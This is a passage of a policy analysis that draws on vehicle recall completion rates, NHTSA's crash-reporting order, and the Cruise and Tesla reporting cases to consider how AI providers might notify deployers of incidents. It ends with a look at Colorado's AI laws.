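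By the spring of 2012, another duty would probably have achieved little, because people at GM knew the switch was dangerous and were already ignoring a five-day deadline. If a customer notice had depended on the same committee's vote, it would have been just as late. A heavier penalty might have made some difference, because the maximum fine was less than 1% of a year's profit.

A duty to notify customers would have done less against Takata's fraud. A company that was sending its customers false test results would presumably have sent them false notices too, and fraud was already a crime. The duty might have helped more with the ruptures. If Takata had been required to tell all 11 manufacturers the date and place of each rupture and the inflator's age and type, they could have checked Takata's explanation that only certain batches were defective. Ruptures in inflators from supposedly good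 batches would have cast doubt on it. Takata might have left out some ruptures, but Honda knew about those in its own cars and could have revealed that they were missing.

For that check to work with AI, deployers would need to see enough of a notice to tell whether it included their own incident. They would also need a way to contact other deployers, because otherwise the provider would be the only source of information about its own fault.

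## Do recall notices get the defect fixed?

After a recall notice, the owner usually has to take the car to a dealer, and many owners never do. For vehicle recalls that began in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4%, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). That is the highest rate since at least 2014. The lowest was 61.5%, for 2021. Completion rates differ greatly between new and old cars, and the averages depend on what NHTSA counts and when.

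### What the completion rate measures

NHTSA calculates the rate for each recall like this:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

A vehicle also counts as remedied if a dealer inspects it and finds it needs no repair (NHTSA, *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, 2025).

A Toyota recall of 1,716 vehicles, for an airbag that might not deploy, shows how much the subtraction and the date can matter. The counts come from NHTSA (2026), and the percentages follow from them:

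| End of quarter | Remedied | Unreachable | Share of all vehicles | Share of reachable vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 660 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 1,104 | 134 | 64% | 70% |
| March 2026 | 1,359 | 135 | 79% | 86% |
| June 2026 | 1,389 | 135 | 81% | 88% |

By June 2026, excluding unreachable vehicles had raised the rate by seven percentage points with no additional repairs. Excluding scrapped cars is reasonable, but the unreachable category also includes cars whose owners' letters came back undelivered, and those cars may still be on the road with the defect. NHTSA can't verify the repairs or the exclusions, because manufacturers don't have to supply enough detail.

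NHTSA's studies generally use the fifth quarterly report, so that older recalls don't look better just because they have had more time. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* uses the eighth and notes that recalls never expire.

An average completion rate also depends on whether larger recalls count for more. In 2020 Fiat Chrysler (FCA) completed 100% of a recall covering about 700 vehicles and 86% of another covering about 3,000. The simple average of the two rates is 93%, but only 89% of the vehicles got the remedy.

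### Old cars and late repairs

Vehicle age is the strongest known influence on whether a recalled vehicle gets repaired. For light vehicles recalled between 2018 and 2022, NHTSA found a completion rate of 84.1% when the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old, 62.6% at four to nine years, and 34.2% at ten years or more. The gap between individual old and new cars is probably wider, because manufacturers report one total per recall, and a recall whose oldest car is 12 may include many newer ones.

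New cars tend to go back for servicing to a franchised dealer who knows the owner, while older cars go to independent garages and change hands. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls get a new owner or address each year. At that rate, if the changes are spread evenly, a two-year-old mailing list would be wrong for about half of these vehicles (1 − 0.7²). In one trial, door-to-door canvassers found nearly half of the registration details inaccurate. Neither figure separates the effect of resale from that of the car's age.

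Owners are also less likely to respond if the repair isn't ready. According to NHTSA, the completion rate is roughly 67% when the manufacturer offers a remedy within 60 days and 45% when it takes a year. Another version from the same month, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), gives 80% and 50%, so the decline is more certain than its size.

Larger recalls tend to take longer to get a final remedy. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had one within 60 days, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Since about a fifth of recalls missed that window, NHTSA's separate estimate that only 3% need an interim letter looks far too low.

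NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors of a recall's completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired. The best three were vehicle age, delay and the manufacturer. A statistical model using only these three came within ten percentage points of the true rate for 61% of recalls and was further off for the other 39%.

Completion rates also depend on ownership records. For 2024 recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment, average completion rates ranged from 12.3% to 57.3%. NHTSA says these rates are lower than those for vehicles mainly because states register vehicles, which makes their owners easier to find.

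### The Takata airbags still on the road

The Takata recalls involved many old cars and a severe shortage of replacement inflators. For recalls from 2010 to 2022, Mercedes-Benz had a completion rate of 12.2% for its Takata recalls and 70.2% for its others. NHTSA took these figures mostly from the fifth quarter of reporting.

NHTSA's 2015 order on Takata airbags gave the riskiest cars priority for parts, and an independent monitor tracked the repairs. By late 2020 the completion rate was 79% across ten of the 12 priority groups, according to a monitor's report published by NHTSA. NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, an earlier report by the monitor, says the number of unrepaired inflators had fallen not only through repairs but also because manufacturers had accounted for vehicles that were scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise unreachable.

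In February 2026, more than 5 million vehicles still had defective Takata airbags, according to a press release from CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories (Digital Dealer, *CARFAX*, 2026). The figure is best treated as rough because CARFAX benefits from the publicity. The same month, FCA told the owners of its last unrepaired cars, about 225,000 of them, to stop driving them. NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles with Unrepaired Takata* reports 28 confirmed US deaths from the inflators.

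### What gets owners to respond

Most of the evidence on how to reach owners also comes from Takata, because NHTSA's order made manufacturers try much more than a letter. NHTSA's 2026 study and GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describe several trials. These are the clearest results, all from NHTSA's study:

| What changed | How the trial worked | Reported result |
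|---|---|---|
| State motor vehicle departments sent the letter | Letters to about 4.6 million owners in 2019 | Repair rates rose, in some states by more than 300% |
| A toll authority sent an email | About 37,000 emails in Virginia | Completion rates 8 to 10 times those of other outreach |
| An insurer put its name on the message | One manufacturer's pilot | A completion rate 350% higher than usual |
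| Independent garages got paid for referrals | Comparison with garages that got no payment | Completion almost doubled |
| Dealers or technicians repaired cars at auction | One auction facility in 2018 | About 90% of the recalled cars traded there got the repair |

Multiples like these can still mean a low response rate. If 1% of owners respond to an ordinary mailing, a rate 350% higher is only 4.5%. NHTSA doesn't describe any of these trials as randomised, and says the field lacks peer-reviewed research that could establish what causes owners to act. The toll authority, for instance, may have done well because it had current email addresses.

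The evidence on wording is weaker because it comes from focus groups and interviews, which don't measure how many more owners would get the repair. They suggested that "kill" and "explode" work better than "defective" or "faulty". Many owners who had received Takata notices thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate, so plainer wording would probably help.

The effect of severity is also hard to isolate. GAO concluded from its literature review and interviews that owners are more likely to act when they consider a defect dangerous. NHTSA searched recall descriptions for words such as "crash", "fire" and "death", and none was among its three best predictors. These words are a poor measure of severity, since even a recall for a misprinted tyre-pressure label can mention a crash.

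The largest improvement came with the most serious warning. Owners of certain 2006 Ford Rangers with Takata airbags had been told not to drive the trucks, and NHTSA reported that the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October. They also had priority for parts, so the increase can't all be attributed to the warning.

Repeated contact seems to help. In a 2017 study by the Takata monitor, two-thirds of survey respondents wanted several notices a month about an urgent risk, and focus groups suggested weekly contact. Some owners who had received several notices couldn't remember any of them.

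That doesn't rule out notice fatigue, but neither NHTSA nor GAO reports a measurement of it. GAO interviewed eight manufacturers, and five said their impression was that outreach strategies become less effective over time. The Takata evidence concerns repeated reminders about one deadly defect. It can't show how soon AI deployers would stop reading notices, because they would be more likely to get many about different faults, most of them minor.

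### Repairs over the air

A growing number of recalls don't require a dealer visit because the manufacturer can send new software to the car. By NHTSA's count, the number of vehicles covered by recalls that used over-the-air updates for all or part of the remedy rose from about 2 million in 2021 to a peak of 6.8 million in 2024, then fell to 4.4 million in 2025. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have so little to do.

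In 2021, NHTSA and Tesla argued about whether a manufacturer that can repair cars this way still needs to file a recall. That August, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver is supposed to supervise it. In late September, Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but did not file a recall. On 12 October, NHTSA wrote to ask why. It told Tesla that a manufacturer must also file a recall when its update reduces an unreasonable safety risk from a defect.

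A manufacturer can fairly reply that an improvement isn't an admission of a defect. If it had to file a recall whenever it made its software safer, it might improve the software less often. But Tesla released its update about six weeks into an investigation of the situation the update addressed. Without a recall, owners get no letter, NHTSA gets no chronology of what the manufacturer knew, and nobody has to report how many cars have the new software.

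Filing a recall needn't delay a remote fix. Later that October, Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars because a different update had caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. By the time Tesla filed the recall, over 99% of the cars had already installed its correction.

The Autopilot investigation led to a much bigger recall in December 2023, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, or nearly every Tesla in the United States with the steering feature. NHTSA had found that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disputed the analysis but agreed to the recall. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

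In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate. Some cars had crashed after receiving the update (NHTSA soon put the number at 20), and the agency's tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it.

A car with the update counts as remedied whether or not the update works, so Tesla could have had a completion rate of almost 100% without fixing the problem. However, opening an inquiry doesn't establish that the remedy failed, and a count of later crashes doesn't show how many the update prevented.

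Updates that are not part of a recall are harder to track. A 2002 rule requires manufacturers to send NHTSA copies of their messages about defects, but they have differed on how it applies to remote updates. By 2023, when NHTSA included remote updates in its 24 proposed changes, some manufacturers had begun reporting updates that fixed bugs. For updates not described in a service bulletin, NHTSA wanted to specify which ones manufacturers must report and how. It also wanted manufacturers to label each message by type, so that people could search for updates, and to submit messages every two weeks instead of monthly.

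### Why fixing the model centrally isn't enough

A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can do even better than Tesla, because it can replace the model for everyone at once without waiting for customers to install an update. The provider might then argue that customers no longer need a notice.

In the earlier example, 400 deployers each send 50,000 requests a month to a model that sometimes drops the word "not". Suppose all the deployers are clinics, the fault lasts three months, and the model makes this error in one summary out of 10,000. That makes 6,000 errors in 60 million summaries. At the earlier rate of one harm per 200,000 requests, about 300 of these errors have already harmed someone. The provider's fix prevents new errors, but the other 5,700 are still in patients' records, where a doctor may rely on one next year.

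Each clinic has about 15 of these errors among 150,000 summaries. It can't reread them all, but if it knows the dates and the type of error, it can start with summaries that mention drugs or allergies. If it has kept the recordings, it can also run them through the corrected model and compare the new summaries with the old ones.

Deployers may have other work to do as well:

- **Retesting.** A correction can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and a deployer may have written its own instructions to work around the fault.
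- **Warning users.** Patients may have copies of their summaries, and a clinic can't correct those by changing its own records.
- **Undoing decisions.** An employer that rejected applicants because of a fault may need to reconsider them, and a bank may need to reopen loan applications.

Some copies of the model won't receive the fix. A deployer can often pin a version, which means staying on one release so that its product doesn't change unexpectedly. It can also fine-tune a model by training it further on its own data. If the model is open-weight, the deployer can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on its own computers.

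| How the deployer uses the model | Can the provider fix it centrally? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Latest hosted version | Yes | Retest and review past outputs |
| Pinned hosted version | Only by changing or withdrawing a version it promised to keep stable | Move to a corrected version, then the same |
| Fine-tuned copy on the provider's servers | Usually not without retraining it | Retrain, then the same |
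| Downloaded weights | No | Find every copy, replace it, then the same |

Pinned versions are like older cars whose owners still visit the dealer, because the provider can see who is using them. Downloaded weights are more like cars that have been resold several times, since anyone may have copied, altered or renamed them, and the provider may not know who has them now. They may be even closer to child seats, because there was never a register of owners. Letting people register when they download a model would help, but the provider would still miss anyone who got a copy from someone else.

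A provider can withdraw a pinned version from its servers. A carmaker can't withdraw cars it has already sold, but a government can refuse to register them. Australia temporarily did this for cars with unrepaired Takata airbags and reached a completion rate of 99.9%, according to NHTSA. NHTSA also cautions that a registration ban in the United States would fall hardest on households with few other ways to travel. Suddenly withdrawing a model version could likewise leave a clinic without software it depends on, so except in an emergency the provider should set a deadline and have a tested replacement ready.

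### Measuring more than delivery

An email system can report that it delivered a notice to all 400 deployers within a minute. To find out whether the notice did any good, a regulator could ask for four further figures:

| Measure | What to count | What delivery figures would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notices acknowledged | Deployers where a responsible person has confirmed receipt | An email in an inbox nobody reads |
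| Affected uses checked | Products and tasks that the deployer has tested or ruled out | A second product that uses the same model |
| Versions retired | Requests and known copies still using the faulty version | Pinned and fine-tuned copies |
| Past harm reviewed | Deployers that have checked earlier outputs and acted on any errors | Wrong summaries already in patients' records |

Suppose 396 of the 400 deployers receive the notice, 320 acknowledge it, 240 check their uses and 120 review past outputs. The delivery rate is 99%, but only 30% of deployers have looked for harm that has already happened. That would be a poor result if most of the 400 were clinics, but possibly a good one if most used the model to draft advertisements. The review rate should therefore cover only deployers whose past errors could still matter.

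Vehicle recalls suggest rules for the counting. Providers should report the figures at fixed intervals, such as seven, 30 and 90 days, and separately list the deployers they couldn't reach instead of dropping them from the total. They should give each figure by number of deployers and by volume of use, since one large deployer may account for more requests than 100 small ones. A deployer that checks and finds itself unaffected should count as finished, like a car that a dealer inspects and finds sound.

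The provider can't make a clinic review its records, so penalising it for every low figure would be unfair. NHTSA has the same difficulty with carmakers, which can't make owners get their cars repaired. It compares each recall's completion rate with a forecast and, when the rate falls short, may ask the manufacturer to notify owners again. An AI regulator could require the provider to notify deployers again, by telephone or through a different contact, if they haven't acknowledged the first notice. Deployers in sensitive fields such as medicine could have their own duty to review past outputs once notified.

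## What happened when driving software came under crash reporting?

Early warning reports are mostly counts, and they reach NHTSA months after the events. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to file a separate report, usually within days, on each serious crash involving software that drives cars. NHTSA already had the power to order any person to file reports, so it didn't need a new regulation. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch, Mobileye and Nvidia.

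The order covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, needs a driver to supervise it constantly. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

### Which crashes count

These are the current rules, from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
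|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

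A crash counts if the system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, or if the driver tried and failed to switch the system on in that time. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver just before the impact. An operator also has to report a crash if its robotaxi brakes suddenly and two other cars collide as a result, even if the robotaxi hits nothing.

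The deadline starts running when the company receives notice, which the order defines very broadly. A signal from the car, a lawsuit or a newspaper article is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. Under the early warning rules, by contrast, a manufacturer can wait for a claim or for a notice that alleges a defect.

The form asks for the vehicle, the place, the road conditions, the worst injury, how the company learned of the crash, the car's software version, and a written account of what happened. It also asks whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system was built for. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep the software version, the design domain and the written account confidential. An AI deployer trying to find out whether it had the same fault would most need the software version and the written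 account.

Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. That maximum is roughly four times the $35 million GM paid in 2014.

### What changed in June 2025

Early in the second Trump administration there was speculation that NHTSA would repeal the order, as the law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, noted. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it. The amended version took effect on 16 June 2025 and made these main changes:

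- The most serious crashes used to require a report within one day, and companies now have five.
- Driver-assistance crashes no longer count just because a vehicle needed towing.
- Minor damage to an automated car no longer counts if another vehicle ran into it.
- Companies don't have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or update an old report when they have learned nothing new.
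- If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one has to report.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend about 19,200 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,300. Most of the cuts are sensible, since monthly forms filed when nothing had happened were of little use. The last change is more doubtful, because two reports on one crash let the agency check one company's account against the other's. A comparison of this kind first exposed Honda's missing claims. Duplicate reports do inflate the totals, but NHTSA already gives reports of the same crash a common number where it can match them.

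In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to 14 public comments, most of them from commenters who supported the order but wanted changes. The agency declined to add near misses, miles driven or independent verification. The order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

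NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The previous approval was granted in March 2023 for three years, so NHTSA had to ask for it to be reinstated. Companies evidently kept reporting in the meantime, because the public data include reports up to 15 May 2026. But a company that didn't want to report could cite a lapse in approval as a reason not to.

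### Why a safer company can look more dangerous

Each report covers a single incident. In its study of early warning reports, NHTSA found this kind of data more useful than counts. The reports are good for finding crashes worth investigating but bad for comparing companies.

The most obvious problem is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. A company with 50 crashes in a million miles would look the same as one with 50 crashes in 100 million miles.

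A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA explains on *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where it publishes the crash data, that robotaxis usually record a lot of data and send it to the operator quickly. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some can't transmit crash data. Their manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner tells them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

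Suppose two carmakers' customers each drive 100 million miles a year with driver assistance on. Company A's cars transmit crash data automatically, while Company B relies on complaints and lawsuits:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 150 |
| Share the company learns about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 30 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.95 | 0.30 |
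| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Company A appears about three times as dangerous as Company B, even though its cars crash a third less often. Adding the miles driven doesn't correct this, because some crashes are still missing from the data.

A regulator could estimate how many crashes each company misses by comparing its reports with an independent list of them. If police records contain 40 of Company B's crashes and Company B reported eight of those, it probably learns of about 20% of its crashes, so its 30 reports would imply a total of about 150. But serious crashes are more likely to reach both the police and the company, so this method would overestimate the share Company B learns of.

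An AI provider that made it easy for deployers to report problems would be at the same disadvantage as Company A, because it would receive more reports even though its model was no worse. A regulator that ranked providers by their number of reports would penalize that provider for making reporting easy. The regulator would do better to ask each provider how it learned of each incident, as NHTSA's form does, and what share of its deployers have a working way to report.

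### Redacted accounts

Confidentiality makes the public data much less useful. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the news site Electrek, found that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports. Tesla redacts the written account in 99.9% of its reports, and the software version and design domain in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their accounts. Lambert thinks Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's, so the 85% doesn't show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous.

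NHTSA tells companies to claim confidentiality only for specific information that qualifies. Tesla's 99.9% rate of claiming confidentiality suggests that this instruction has had no effect on the company. But once a company has properly filed a claim, NHTSA has to keep the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

NHTSA can still read the full reports, so the redactions mainly affect everyone else. Lambert gets around them by matching the remaining details, such as the city, month, vehicle and time, to fatal crashes in local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more crashes identified this way in November. The matching is slow and works only when a crash was serious enough to make the news.

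### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included what happened after the first impact. It then filed its one-day report, whose written account ended at the first stop, according to the consent order that Cruise later signed with NHTSA. The ten-day report also left out the dragging, which Cruise first described in an updated report the following month. California's regulators apparently saw less, because the first video Cruise showed them ended when the car stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors,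 Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*.

Cruise's written report left out the worst part of what the video showed. NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested from Cruise (SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024)). The written account still mattered because NHTSA's staff and the public would normally search it. If AI providers had to submit the original requests and outputs along with their description of an incident, regulators could check the description in the same way.

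Cruise paid three fairly small penalties:

- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors imposed a criminal fine of $500,000 that November, as part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.
- California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

In the NHTSA case, Cruise said it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. That is hard to reconcile with its admission about six weeks later that it had submitted a false report. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case partly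 because Cruise had investigated itself promptly and cooperated (Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

A regulator that can suspend a product has a much stronger threat than a fine. Losing its permit probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operations across the country. NHTSA also required Cruise to submit a plan to improve its reporting, report regularly on its operations and meet with the agency quarterly (Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024)).

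### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had filed many of them in a single batch and others one at a time. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

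NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 suspect reports. NHTSA also said it had information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have reported to NHTSA. In a revised letter with the same title, dated 10 October, NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had seen in a newspaper. It also asked what Tesla does when a lawsuit alleges that the software was on but the car's data don't confirm it. Under the order, an unverified allegation is enough to require a report.

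NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every outage that might have affected its reporting since August 2021, and for details of any faulty communication modules in the cars. These details matter because the reporting deadline depends on when Tesla had notice of a crash. Tesla may not have known about a crash if a broken module never sent the data. But if the data reached Tesla's servers and a faulty program failed to flag them, Tesla arguably had notice all along, because notice under the order includes information received "in any form", including reports from the vehicle.

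Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty by early December 2026, more than 15 months after it opened the inquiry. Late reports don't prove that Tesla hid anything, and a company that finds old crashes in its data should report them. But until Tesla reported those crashes, people outside the company could have learned that they were missing only from another source, such as the newspaper story about the four deaths.

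An AI provider could have the same problem if complaints sit in a support system that its safety team never searches. If the deadline ran from when the safety team read a complaint, the provider could delay its report for months by reading slowly. The deadline should run from when the complaint arrived, as it arguably does for Tesla.

### When the operator owns every car

A month after the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The Standing General Order treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so a manufacturer must recall defective software just as it must recall a defective airbag.

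A company that operates its own fleet, as Waymo also does, can carry out such a recall easily. It knows which version each car has, can install the new one itself and can keep a car off the road until it has done so. Because it owns the cars, it has no other owners to find or send letters to.

These cases therefore test whether a company tells a regulator the truth about an incident, but not whether a provider would warn several hundred independent customers, some of which might leave.

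Companies that supply driving software to several carmakers are a closer match to AI providers. The order requires a supplier to report crashes in any vehicle that has its software. But if the carmaker has already reported a crash, the supplier usually doesn't have to, and neither has to tell other carmakers that use the same software. Those carmakers could look for similar crashes in NHTSA's monthly data, which they can't do with early warning counts of warranty claims. However, if the first carmaker redacts the software version and the written account, the others may not be able to tell whether the crash concerns them.

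### What the AV Safety Data Act would add

A bill in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Safety Data Act* (2025) in July 2025, and the Senate has a companion bill, S. 3742. The bill would give NHTSA 90 days to write the Standing General Order's requirements into a regulation and add a monthly report with three kinds of information:

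- **Miles driven** on public roads, broken down by model, major software version, type of road and location, and by whether anyone was in the car.
- **Injuries** to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.
- **Unplanned stoppages**, in which a car gets stuck in a traffic lane or obstructs public transport, emergency services or roadworks.

The breakdown by software version is the most useful part for AI. Suppose an old version has ten crashes in 50 million miles and a new one has six in 10 million. The new version has fewer crashes in total but three times as many per mile. If the two versions were equally safe, the new one would have six or more of the 16 crashes only about 4% of the time, which is a good reason to look closer, though not proof that it is less safe. AI providers could similarly report how many requests each model version handled, a figure they usually need for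 billing.

The bill would add stoppages to what companies must report, since the current order covers only crashes. Companies don't have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without causing a collision. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses, partly because of the extra work for companies. Less than two months later, the head of the agency told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA evidently found this pattern without mandatory reports, but such reports would make it easier to measure. Under the bill, companies would report the software version, the location and the number of seconds before they intervened for each stoppage.

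The bill would also require NHTSA to publish everything companies submit, in machine-readable form. It doesn't mention confidentiality claims, so it is unclear whether Tesla could keep redacting its accounts of crashes. NHTSA could not reduce the requirements for ten years, which would protect them from a change of administration but might also lock in reporting fields that turn out to be useless.

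Neither version of the bill appears to have become law by December 2026. The House text would not remove Company A's disadvantage, because it requires companies to count their miles but not to get better at detecting crashes.

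## Which AI laws already require notice to deployers?

As of early December 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a provider to tell every deployer about an incident. Under most AI incident rules, as under NHTSA's crash order, the company reports to a government office, and other customers learn only what that office passes on. A few laws do require notice to customers, but the requirement is triggered by something other than an incident, such as a software update.

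The table includes a Colorado act that never took effect and two rules from outside AI law.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) | The system has probably caused discrimination | Attorney general, all known deployers and other developers | 90 days | Never |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A material update, or a change in intended use, limitations or risk mitigation | Each deployer | "Within a reasonable time" | 1 January 2027 |
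| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think that a high-risk system breaches the Act | Distributors and, "where applicable", deployers | None stated for the notice | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A deployer identifies a serious incident | The system's provider, then authorities | Immediately | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Same in practice |
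| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | State government | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US bank service provider rule | A computer incident likely to disrupt a service for four hours or more | Each affected bank customer | As soon as possible | April 2022 |
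| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Authorities, affected users and, where appropriate, all users | 24 hours for the first report to authorities, no fixed limit for users | 11 September 2026 |

### The duty Colorado repealed

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, came closest to requiring a company to notify all its customers of an incident. It regulated AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The developer, meaning the company that makes or supplies the system, had to warn the attorney general and all known deployers about risks of discrimination. It had to do so within 90 days of finding through its own testing that the system had probably caused discrimination, or of receiving a credible report from a deployer that it had. One employer's report about a hiring tool could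 therefore have led to a warning to every other employer known to use it.

This duty was narrow. It covered only discrimination, so a tool that made equally bad decisions about everyone would not have triggered it. It also applied only once the system had probably harmed somebody, which left out faults that a developer found before they caused harm. And 90 days is a long wait, since the fault in the earlier example would cause about 300 harms in that time.

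xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI argued that the act severely burdened AI development and would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The legislature then moved quickly. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced a replacement on 1 May and that the governor signed it on 14 May. Nobody ever had to comply with the 90-day rule, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

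### What Colorado requires from January 2027

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and produces outputs, such as scores or recommendations, that people use in making decisions about an individual. The act applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The developer must give each deployer documentation that includes the system's known limitations and risks. It must also notify each deployer of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to the intended use, limitations or risk mitigation.

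The broad definition of a material update covers patches, new versions, and changes to model parameters or default settings, if the developer knows or should know that the change is likely to affect the system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. Bug fixes are exempt only if they have no such effect. A developer would therefore break the law if it quietly corrected a hiring tool, as GM did with its ignition switch in 2006, and the correction changed how the tool ranked applicants. A change like Anthropic's lowering of its default reasoning effort in March 2026 could also count if it affected a covered product.

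A developer can use public release notes, but only if it tells each deployer directly that it has published them. A status page that customers have to remember to check, like the one Anthropic used in September 2025, would not be enough.

The act has no express incident trigger, which matters most when a developer finds a fault and changes nothing. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool learns that it has been marking down applicants with gaps in their careers. There are two plausible readings of the developer's duty:

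- The fault is now a "known limitation" that belongs in the documentation. Adding it changes the stated limitations, so every deployer must receive a notice.
- The tool has behaved this way since its release. Nothing about it has changed, so there is nothing to announce until the developer fixes it.

The first reading fits the purpose of the documentation better, because a list of known limitations is of little use if it omits those discovered after the sale. But the second is a reasonable reading of the word "changes", and a developer worried about lawsuits would have good reason to adopt it.

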